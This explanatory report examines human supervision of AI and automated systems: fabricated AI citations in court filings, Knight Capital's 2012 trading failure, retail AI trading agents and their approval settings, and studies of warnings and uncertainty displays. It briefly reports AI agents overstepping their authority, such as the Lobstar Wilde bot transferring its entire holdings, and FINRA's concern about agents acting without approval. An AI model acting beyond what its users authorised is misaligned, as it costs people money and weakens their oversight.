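Trusting specialist tools is a more understandable mistake, because lawyers have relied on commercial databases for decades. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the company that owns Westlaw. The lawyer's brief contained two false quotations and cited legal commentary that did not exist. The appeals court disqualified the lawyer, denied payment for the work already done, and referred the matter to the bar. It said the risk remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor the tool.

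Courts sometimes excuse a lawyer who trusts a reputable source. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that had appeared in Bloomberg Law. The judge accepted that the mistake was unintentional and refused to impose sanctions.

Of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill found only 117 that named the AI tool. About 57 named ChatGPT or one of its models, and roughly 30 to 40 named a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which kind of tool is more reliable, because we don't know how much lawyers use each. Lawyers may also be more willing to admit using a legal product, since that makes them look more careful.

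The test by Magesh and colleagues is better evidence because they put the same questions to several tools. GPT-4, a general model, gave a wrong or unsupported answer 43% of the time, compared with 17% to 33% for the specialist products. The specialist products were better than GPT-4 but still far too unreliable to use unchecked, at least in 2024 and on questions that the researchers had partly chosen to be difficult.

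Newer models seem to invent fewer sources. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports on an analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The latest models rarely or never cited nonexistent academic work. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and it did not test legal citations.

Even a low error rate causes trouble in a long brief. Suppose that each citation has a 1% chance of being false and a brief has 30 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is false is

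1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

If the lawyer checks every citation and catches 90% of the false ones, the chance that any false citation remains falls to about 3%. A lawyer who spot-checks three citations and finds them correct still knows little about the other 27.

### Do fines pay for the checking?

Vaquill puts the median financial penalty or fee award against American lawyers at $3,000 and the largest at $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers in that case had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported, which the court called a cover-up.

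A $3,000 penalty may not make checking worthwhile by itself. Suppose checking the brief with 30 citations takes two and a half hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $750. If the brief has a 26% chance of containing a false citation and the court would notice half the time, the expected penalty for not checking is $390. The rest of the incentive has to come from the risk of suspension, a damaged reputation or lost clients. The calculation also depends on how lawyers charge, because clients billed by the hour pay for the checking, while lawyers who charge a fixed fee absorb the cost themselves.

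The client can lose more than the lawyer. In *Flycatcher*, the court entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost without a decision on the merits. In another case, a California judge allowed a defendant to remove the invented citations from a motion and refile it, but not to replace them with real ones. Such penalties frighten lawyers more than a small fine does, but they also punish the client, who probably had no way to check the brief.

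People representing themselves have no law licence to lose. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 in the United States who had received financial sanctions since the second half of 2023. Charlotin told the outlet that many of them were also vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly bring groundless cases. Courts can also refuse to consider a filing or dismiss a claim, but penalties won't deter a person who has never heard of them, can't afford a lawyer and doesn't know that chatbots invent cases.

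### Certificates and citation checkers

Some courts require lawyers to certify whether they used AI or checked its output. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar rule for its own cases but decided not to adopt it.

A certificate reminds people of the rules when they file, which may help those who don't know them, and it removes the excuse of ignorance. But lawyers already certify their filings under Rule 11, and someone who signs a brief without reading it can just as easily sign a second statement. A certificate that covers only AI may also miss people who don't realise that their search engine used it. The new rule described by UNC Law Library avoids this problem by requiring filers to verify the authorities they cite,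 however they found them.

Shay Elbaum's proposal, also in *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?*, would make filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. They would at least have to look for the document, which is more useful than signing another statement. But filers could still attach fake cases, as the lawyers in *Mata* did when they supplied copies of invented opinions, so a court would need a copy or link from a recognised database.

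Software can do the simplest part of the check, which is comparing AI's work with real court records. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers free tools for this. They give the lawyer independent information that a second chatbot can't. A court could run the same check on every filing it receives.

Rejecting filings automatically would be risky, though, because no database is complete. If a database lacked 2% of real cases, about 45% of briefs with 30 real citations would trigger at least one false alarm. Sending the filer a list of unmatched citations to explain would be more sensible. Barago likewise advises lawyers who can't find a case in Westlaw or Lexis to check the court's own docket before concluding that it is fake.

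After finding a case, a lawyer also has to check that it supports the point it is cited for. Barago gives the example of an opinion cited for one standard of review when it applied another. A citation checker would find the opinion and might pass it. Lee welcomes tools that catch obvious invented citations but doubts that such citations are an easy technical problem. If software removes the fake cases and lawyers take this as proof that a brief is sound, they may pay less attention to the misread cases that remain.

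### Have sanctions changed anything?

Charlotin's quarterly count has begun to fall after rising rapidly in 2025, though the decline may not last. He told Robert that he had recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth.

The counts for recent quarters will probably rise as more decisions are added. The database grew by about 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but it listed only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least about 33 of the additions must have been from earlier quarters. When the database held about 1,400 cases, Charlotin said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the number of decisions had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter. The totals for the first two quarters of the year are now well above that.

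If the decline is real, deterrence is only one possible cause. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". Judges may also have grown tired of writing about them. AI use has probably not fallen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

Comparing lawyers with people representing themselves could help distinguish these explanations. Better models should reduce errors in both groups, while professional discipline should mainly affect lawyers. At the start of June, UNC Law Library put lawyers' share of the American cases at about 40%. Subtracting those cases from Vaquill's October count suggests that lawyers accounted for roughly 38% of the cases added since. That difference is too small to suggest that sanctions are working, though AI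 use may have grown at different rates in the two groups.

Repeat offenders give more reason to doubt that lawyers check what AI writes for them. Scientific American describes a lawyer who promised a court that he would not cite invented cases again, then cited another at the end of the next sentence. At least one other lawyer received a sanction that week for filing more invented material after a warning. These lawyers may be unusual, since those who stopped after being caught would not appear in the database again.

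National Magazine argues that no institutional response has slowed the rise in Canada, and that all of them have targeted the people who use AI instead of the companies that make it. The Canadian figures end in April, before the worldwide decline became visible, and the rise might have been steeper without sanctions. But the argument about targets is a good one, because if better models are the main reason for the recent decline, changes to the product have done more than three years of warnings to users.

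### Judges have the same problem

Lawyer Ex Machina's *Chag Pesach Semeach/Happy Easter* (2026) reports a survey in which 60% of the federal judges who responded had used a generative AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

In 2025 two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew error-filled decisions that an intern in one case and a law clerk in the other had prepared with AI. Neither draft had gone through the usual review. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, interim guidance recommends independently verifying all AI output and cautions judges against delegating decisions to AI. Sullivan & Cromwell gave its lawyers much the same instruction.

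In a California dispute over custody of a dog named Kyra, two lawyers and a judge failed to catch a fabricated citation. Techdirt, a technology news site, traces it from a blog post on Reddit to one party's declaration and then to a letter from that party's lawyer. The opposing lawyer copied it into a draft order, which the judge signed, and the citation appeared again in filings on appeal. The appeals court published its opinion to emphasise that "courts and attorneys alike" must protect the law from invented cases. However, Rule 11 and its state equivalents provide for sanctions against the people who file documents, not judges, and a litigant who loses because of a judge's unchecked citation generally has to appeal.

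## What does human supervision achieve in trading?

In trading firms, human supervision works mainly through automatic limits that staff set in advance, because the software sends orders faster than anyone can read them. Retail customers who use AI tools can often approve each trade, which leaves the decision with them, but almost no public evidence shows that this prevents bad trades.

### Why nobody approves each order

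On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That is nearly 1,500 trades a second. A person who spent five seconds approving each trade would have needed about 5,600 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work.

Even at normal volumes, a price can change before a person finishes reading the order, so firms apply human judgement earlier. Staff test the software before it trades and set pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that block an order before it reaches the market. Once the software is running, people monitor its overall activity and can cancel all outstanding orders at once with a kill switch.

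Pre-trade controls avoid the boredom and growing trust in the system that affect drivers and radiologists, but they only stop errors that somebody thought to define. For instance, a limit on the size of each order would let through thousands of small orders sent by mistake.

### The American and European rules

The main American requirement is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar venue, including those that give customers access. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block three kinds of order:

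- Orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- Orders with an abnormal price or size, whether singly or over a short period.
- Orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm are more specific about what people must do. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, divides the work between software and staff.

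| Stage | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Runs in a test environment separate from live trading | Someone whom senior management has chosen authorises the launch |
| Before each order | Blocks orders that break limits on price, value, volume or number of messages | Staff set the limits and can release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances |
| After a set number of repeated trades | Disables the trading system | A designated employee decides whether to turn it back on |
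| During trading | Raises an alert within five seconds of a problem | The trader and an independent risk team monitor activity and respond |
| In an emergency | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders | Staff decide when to use the kill switch |

RTS 6 also covers most of what a supervisor needs to do the job well. Risk and compliance staff must understand the algorithms, know how to follow up alerts, and have enough authority to challenge the traders. The firm must test its systems once a year at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and they remain in the handbook of the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*.

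The testing requirements have one exemption based on human involvement. It covers software that only chooses investments, provided a person carries out the orders by non-automated means. The exemption makes sense where the concern is a flood of orders, because a person can only place so many. A person offers less protection against a bad investment choice, since they may place whatever order the software suggests.

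### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying most of the findings in the SEC's order. The failure involved ordinary software rather than AI, but it shows what happened when automatic controls were missing and people had to step in.

The software was an order router, which split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. Knight was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code replaced a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted from its servers. The new code also reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

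Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the software and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, the old code would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

In the days before the launch, a technician copying the new code to the router's eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

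Knight's systems began sending staff automated emails about the fault at about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, which left almost an hour and a half to find it before it could do any damage when the market opened at 9:30. The 97 emails sent before the open mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

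When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg. That server turned only 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones. Senior staff soon saw an unusually large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their main monitoring tool could not stop the orders, raised no automatic alerts and did not show the account's limit, so staff had to know the limit themselves. The tool also fell behind when volumes were high and displayed inaccurate figures.

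Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. The team made the problem worse when it removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trades also moved prices, so some other investors traded at worse prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

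### Which control would have stopped it?

The best automatic control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It could have blocked the excess as soon as the router sent orders for more shares than a customer had ordered. Knight had several checks for erroneous orders, but they all came before the router and could not catch errors that the router created. Knight also had a limit on prices, but it did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened.

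A capital limit would have taken effect later but would still have prevented most of the loss. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, an average of $148 million a minute. The account where they built up had a $2 million limit, which the router would have passed in about a second at that pace, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Even a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the router after about three and a half minutes. If the loss was proportional to the positions, that limit would have kept it to around $35 million.

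Faster alerts alone would not have been enough. RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds, but at its average pace Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in that time. A kill switch would then have cancelled the orders still waiting, but could not have reversed completed trades. Someone must also be willing to use the switch before anyone understands the problem, because losses grow while staff look for the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

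A simple human check could also have prevented the incident. The SEC says a second technician reviewing the deployment could have noticed the missed server. That person would have had eight servers to compare before live trading began. The firm's staff later had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a live market, using misleading figures, and made it worse.

### Why didn't Knight have these controls?

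Knight had a strong financial reason to supervise its software well because it bore the trading loss itself, whereas a lawyer who skips a check may leave the client to bear most of the loss. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the market access rule (SEC, 2013), which was less than 3% of what it lost on the trades.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices after a weekend test and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders. When it reviewed its compliance with Rule 15c3-5, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal missing controls.

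The annual certification by Knight's chief executive and senior employees did not catch the problem either. The chief executive's certificate was supposed to state that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but he signed it without noticing that a drafting error made it say only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates, in a report with a similar mistake. Like a lawyer's signature on an unread brief, these signatures only made it clear who was responsible.

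One disaster can't show how well pre-trade controls work in general. Firms presumably block many mistaken orders every day, but no public count appears to exist, so here too a failure rate can't be calculated. The case for the controls rests more on their design, since a limit connected to order entry stops orders that exceed it, provided it is in the right place and staff do not set it too high.

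AI agents may make errors that such limits can't detect. An agent could misread a company's accounts and buy a reasonable number of shares at the market price. Every pre-trade control would pass that order, because its size, price and frequency would be normal.

### What retail customers approve

Retail customers trade slowly enough to review every order, but only some AI products require them to. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood launched its own trading agents in September 2026 for millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Robinhood customers could already connect outside agents. The personal finance site Finder reports that the new agents ask the customer to approve each trade by default.

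| Product | What the customer decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers' connection to Claude | Whether to place each order | Before every trade |
| Robinhood's own agents | Whether to place each order | Before every trade, by default |
| Outside agents connected to Robinhood | The agent's instructions and budget | In advance, with previews of some orders |
| Public's Agents | Whether to activate the agent | Before it starts |
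| SoFi's Composer | The trading rules, which the customer can test on past prices | Before it starts |
| Coinbase for Agents | The budget, the permitted assets and the maximum size of a trade | In advance |

The details on Interactive Brokers come from The Daily Upside's *Robinhood’s New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*, and those on Public, SoFi and Coinbase come from Finder's *What happens to your money*. When a customer asks an outside agent for a trade, Robinhood (2026) promises a preview "when appropriate", so it is unclear which orders the customer will see before they are placed. Customers can turn on a setting that requires their approval for every purchase an agent makes with Robinhood's credit card.

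Having a person approve each trade should work best when the agent has misunderstood the request. In February 2026, a cryptocurrency bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip and instead sent everything it held, which it said was worth about $250,000, even though its developer had told it to "make no mistakes". Finder notes that the bot was not connected to a brokerage account. Anyone who saw a $250,000 tip on a confirmation screen would probably have refused it, and a cap on transfer size would have blocked it without human review.

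A confirmation screen, like a Cortex order ticket, is much less useful when the agent has understood the request but chosen a poor investment. To spot the poor choice, the customer would have to do the research they wanted the agent to do. Robert Persichitte, a financial planner quoted by The Daily Upside, fears that the tool makes people feel they have researched their investments well when they haven't.

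Checking small trades may also not be worth a customer's time. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its trades, each mistake costs 5% of the amount traded, and a check catches 80% of mistakes. Checking a $100 trade then saves four cents on average. For someone who values their time at $60 an hour, that is worthwhile only if the check takes less than about two and a half seconds. For a $10,000 trade, the limit is four minutes. A broker that asks customers to approve both trades with the same tap is training them to tap quickly, so it would be better to ask only when a trade is large or differs from what the customer usually does.

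Approval will become harder to maintain as agents trade more often. Finder reports that Robinhood plans a feature called Agent Loops, which would let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule. If the customer still has to approve each trade, the agent will spend much of its time waiting, but without that requirement the customer will learn about trades only after they happen.

Brokers may also have a financial reason to remove the approval step. Matt Chancey, an adviser, told The Daily Upside that Robinhood makes money when it executes trades, so agents that trade without asking could earn it more. He competes with such products, but the incentive is real. For now, Robinhood's newer agents ask for approval by default.

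### Does "not investment advice" change what people do?

Most of these products come with a notice that they do not give investment advice or that the customer is responsible for the result. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that agents can misinterpret instructions and act on outdated information. It also states that Robinhood "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents that customers connect. The notice gives customers some useful facts about what can go wrong, but it does not state how often these problems occur.

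A company that accepts an adviser's legal duties may still tell customers to rely on their own judgement. Coinbase Advisor, which is separate from Coinbase for Agents, is a registered investment adviser with a fiduciary duty. According to Finder, its disclosures still make customers fully responsible for their trading.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether these notices change how people use AI trading tools. The closest evidence comes from American mutual funds, which must warn in advertisements of their past returns that past performance does not guarantee future results. *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), by Molly Mercer, Alan Palmiter and Ahmed Taha, tested this warning in an experiment with fund advertisements. The standard warning did not make people less willing to invest in the advertised fund or lower the returns they expected. A stronger warning that high past returns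 generally do not persist was much more effective.

The standard warning probably fails because most investors already know that returns are not guaranteed. Many still think a fund with good past returns is likely to do well again, and the stronger warning contradicts that belief. "Not investment advice" has much the same weakness as the standard warning, because a customer can accept that a suggestion is not legally advice and still think it is a good idea.

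If the result carries over to AI, a better notice would say something like "Most people who trade often earn less than the market", or give the agent's own record after costs. This is a guess, because notices about a fund's returns and an agent's reliability may work differently. Customers would also see the agent's notice repeatedly and could learn to ignore it.

Some customers may trade more freely because they think their brokerage account is insured. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, if a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. Finder explains that this protection does not cover losses when an agent makes a bad trade or one the customer did not intend.

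### What regulators say about AI agents

Regulators have mostly said that existing rules still apply. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, first covered AI agents in its annual report for 2026. The report's chapter *GenAI* lists the risk that agents will act without human approval or exceed what the user authorised. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track what agents do, and how to restrict their actions. It does not specify which actions need human approval.

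In January 2026 FINRA described how firms were starting to use AI agents, including some that devise and execute trading strategies. Ruppert writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. The post creates no new requirements. The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026) interprets it to mean that firms remain responsible for supervising what their AI does, however independently it acts.

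European regulators have taken a similar position. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, said in 2024 that a firm's management is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The FCA said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing framework.

These statements clearly apply to a firm that uses AI for its own work, but less clearly to a customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account. FINRA's rules apply "when firms use GenAI", and Robinhood can argue that its customer, not the firm, is using the outside agent. That argument is weaker for the agents that Robinhood itself now offers, although Finder reports that the same disclaimer of supervision applies to them.

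RTS 6 is stricter about a related arrangement, in which a firm lets clients send orders to an exchange under the firm's own trading code. The firm remains responsible for that trading. The clients' orders must pass through the firm's controls, and only the firm may change the limits. This rule was written for professional traders' access to exchanges, not for retail apps, but it shows that regulators can make a broker supervise trades it did not choose.

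In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC asking it to clarify how American rules apply to AI trading agents. Jarvis (2026), in *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, quotes their concern about "investor protection, broker-dealer responsibilities, market integrity, and the accountability of AI developers." According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*, the letter contained 13 questions, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. The lawmakers also worried that agents trained on similar data might make the same trades at once and amplify price swings. Individual customers could not prevent this by reviewing their own orders.

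They urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in 2025, on conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour.

### Could customers have the same controls as firms?

Some of the controls that trading firms use would suit retail agents. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. The customer probably means one purchase a day, but an agent that checks the price every minute might buy each time it finds the stock still down 2%, and so use up a $5,000 account in 50 minutes. The separate account would limit the spending to $5,000, and the customer would get 50 notifications, each after the agent had already bought the stock.

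RTS 6 requires firms to guard against this kind of error with a limit that disables the system after a set number of repeated trades until an employee turns it back on. A retail version could pause the agent after three similar purchases and ask the customer whether to continue. By then the agent would have spent $300, and the customer would have one question to answer, at a point when something might be wrong.

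Brokers could find out fairly easily whether such a pause works better than approving every trade. They already know which proposed trades customers approve, change or reject, and could measure how long customers look at each one. According to Finder, Robinhood has reported that about 200,000 customers opened accounts for outside agents and that trades in these accounts totaled more than $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 per account. These figures don't show how many trades customers previewed or stopped, or whether they were right to stop them.

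A rejection rate alone would not show whether human supervision prevents errors, because customers may reject good trades and approve bad ones. A broker could get a clearer answer by planting errors in simulated accounts, such as an extra zero, a sale instead of a purchase, or the wrong company with a similar name. It could then randomly assign volunteers to review every trade, review only unusual ones, or rely on limits, and count how many errors got through in each group. Robinhood's support team can already compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, so the company could also count how often real agents depart from their instructions.

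## Which warnings and designs change what users do?

Warnings change behaviour most when they appear close to the danger and recommend a specific, easy action. The standing notice under a chat box, which tells every user that the AI can make mistakes, does neither. Experiments in which AI answers included statements of uncertainty have had mixed results. Some wording made people more accurate, while one detailed display of uncertainty made them agree with the AI more often. Software that does part of the checking, as is possible with legal citations, probably prevents more errors than a better-worded warning.

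### How a warning has to work

In 1999 the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues proposed the communication–human information processing model, which breaks a warning's work into stages. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe how a warning passes from a source, such as a manufacturer, through a channel, such as a label or a screen, to a person. That person then has to:

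1. Notice the warning and attend to it long enough to take it in.
2. Understand it.
3. Believe it, and believe that it applies to them.
4. Feel motivated enough to make the effort.
5. Act on it.

Any of these stages can be a bottleneck, according to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001). If 80% of people get through each stage, 33% comply. If 10% notice the warning and 80% still get through each of the other stages, about 4% comply.

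A notice under a chat box can fail at every stage. The user is reading the answer, and the notice sits outside it, usually in small type. Warnings work best when they appear close to the hazard in space and time. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the filing cabinet they were using.

A good warning also has four parts: a signal word such as "Caution", the hazard, its consequences, and how to avoid it. The chat notice describes the hazard only in general terms and leaves out the consequences. It may tell users to check important information, but not which claims to check or where to check them.

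Users can also believe the notice without applying it to the answer they are reading. Nearly everyone knows that chatbots make mistakes, just as most investors know that past returns are not guaranteed. Even when a user suspects a particular answer, checking it may take longer than asking the question did.

Making the notice more prominent may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice about finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Average ratings ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with the bold one, and the differences were not statistically significant.

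The ratings are a poor measure because participants said a disclaimer had moderately influenced them when there was no disclaimer. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. This could be a real problem, but the study is too small to support its subtitle's claim that disclaimers "create overconfidence", and participants didn't have to act on the advice.

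### What studies of product labels found

Research on product labels is much more extensive and has often measured what people do. In 2004 Jennifer Argo and Kelley Main combined 72 results from 39 papers and found that conspicuous labels worked better. Purmehdi (2016), in *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives*, extended their meta-analysis to 243 results from 66 papers, with more than 33,000 participants. The published version, *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), gives the same main figures.

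Purmehdi separated labels that explain how to use a product safely from those that urge people to use less of it or stop. The effects are correlations, where 0 means the label made no difference and 1 means a perfect relationship.

| What the study measured | Labels about safe use | Labels about cutting down or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
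| Judgement, such as how dangerous the product seems | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The two kinds of label had similar effects except on whether people complied. If half of the participants see a label and half of all participants comply, the correlation of 0.39 in the last row means that about 70% of those who see the label comply, compared with 30% of those who don't. The correlation of 0.18 means 59% and 41%.

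Remembering a warning is therefore weak evidence of following it. Safe-use labels had a larger effect on behaviour than on judgement, so people may follow a label's instruction to wear gloves without coming to think the chemical is more dangerous. But different studies measured different stages, so the table doesn't show how the same people went from noticing a label to acting on it.

Some of the behaviour figures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because Purmehdi counted intentions to buy a product or stop smoking as behaviour. The average effect varied with the study method, from 0.32 in laboratory experiments with an unwarned control group and 0.31 in field experiments to 0.14 in surveys.

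None of these studies involved AI, and most were about cigarettes, chemicals or alcohol, but the distinction between the two kinds of label is still useful. A message asking a lawyer to open a linked case before citing it resembles a safe-use label. A message telling people not to use a chatbot for medical advice is closer to a cigarette warning, because it asks them to give up the use they wanted. If the pattern holds for AI, the message to the lawyer should change behaviour more.

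Disclaimers in advertisements have a worse record than safety labels. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, found no evidence that consumers benefit from them. Many AI notices are more like these disclaimers than like a "wear goggles" label.

### Repetition and effort

People become less likely to notice a warning each time they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day will see the same notice more than 7,000 times a year. Wogalter and colleagues add that a familiar warning can still remind people of what they already know about the hazard, even if they barely look at it. The notice may therefore help users who already know how to check an answer, but other users won't learn how from reading it.

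Varying the warning can slow habituation. In one study, people who saw rotating warnings on alcohol labels learned more about the hazards than those who saw a single design. An AI company could improve on random rotation by showing each warning only when it is relevant, for example when an answer contains a drug dose.

Purmehdi's analysis can't establish how much repetition weakens a warning. The average effect of exposure was slightly positive but not statistically significant, and the studies measured exposure inconsistently, some by the number of cigarettes a person smoked each day. Main and Darke (2020), in *Crying Wolf or Ever Vigilant*, mention a broader worry that the large number of warnings makes all of them less effective. Purmehdi found no sign that labels had become less effective over the period the studies covered, but an experiment that shows people a label once or twice is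 a poor test of whether they tire of warnings.

How hard a warning is to follow also matters. Purmehdi suggests that people weigh the time, money and trouble of complying against the benefits, and that this is why labels about stopping do worse. Only four of the papers tested the burden of compliance directly, too few for a separate estimate, but the idea fits the evidence on chatbots and doctors, since a referral is far harder to follow than an instruction to shake a bottle. A company that wants people to check answers can word the request more forcefully or make the check easier, and making it easier is likely to have a longer-lasting effect.

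### When lower trust does harm

Like a human check, a warning can do harm if it makes people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a warning makes people reject an extra 30% of the AI's wrong answers, which they then correct, and an extra 5% of its right answers, which they replace with wrong ones. If the AI is wrong half the time, the warning raises accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the warning lowers accuracy by 3.25 points.

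At an error rate of 5%, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. To stop more wrong answers than right ones, a warning must therefore be more than 19 times as likely to stop a given wrong answer as a given right one. A warning that only makes users more distrustful in general will almost never achieve that. A warning that sends them to a reliable source can, because users who check a right answer will still accept it and lose only time.

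Experiments often use an AI that is wrong half the time, so that agreeing with everything is no better than guessing. This makes it easier to see whether people are thinking for themselves, but it also makes scepticism look more valuable than it would be with a more accurate product.

### AI that says it isn't sure

In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some participants received answers from an AI that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of the groups, half the answers began by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). All participants could look things up.

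| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Said they searched the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| General doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while the effects of the general wording could be due to chance. Because the AI was right on exactly half of the questions, we can roughly estimate from the averages how often people accepted right and wrong answers. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 67% to 52%, while acceptance of right answers stayed above 90%.

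The researchers had assigned the expressions of doubt to questions at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants said they searched the internet on 34% of the questions where the AI's answer expressed doubt and 23% of the rest. Even so, the group with no AI did at least as well as any other, because nearly all of its members looked up the answers.

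How an answer is worded can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers 68% of the time after "I would answer it's", 96% after "I am certain it's" and only 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". If a product attached that last phrase to every answer, people would reject nearly all of them, including the correct ones. Kim's participants were much less easily put off, perhaps because they saw a full answer with links rather than a short guess.

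Microsoft's examples for designers of AI products now include having the AI express doubt in the first person. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises companies to test them with the system's intended users.

A more recent experiment justifies that warning. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a similar set of eight medical questions with 192 people, and the AI was again right on half. The experiment tested numerical estimates of the AI's uncertainty instead of an opening phrase. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no estimates.

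Highlighting individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not change how often people agreed, but made them less confident in their own answers. The scores for each step also made people do less outside checking, such as searching the internet or opening the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

A possible explanation is that people used the scores as a substitute for checking. A user who sees one step with high uncertainty and three with low uncertainty may inspect the first and trust the rest. That would be sensible if the scores were reliable, but language models' confidence is often high even when their answers are wrong. The study can't show that detail alone caused the differences, because the displays also differed in visual design and in how they estimated uncertainty.

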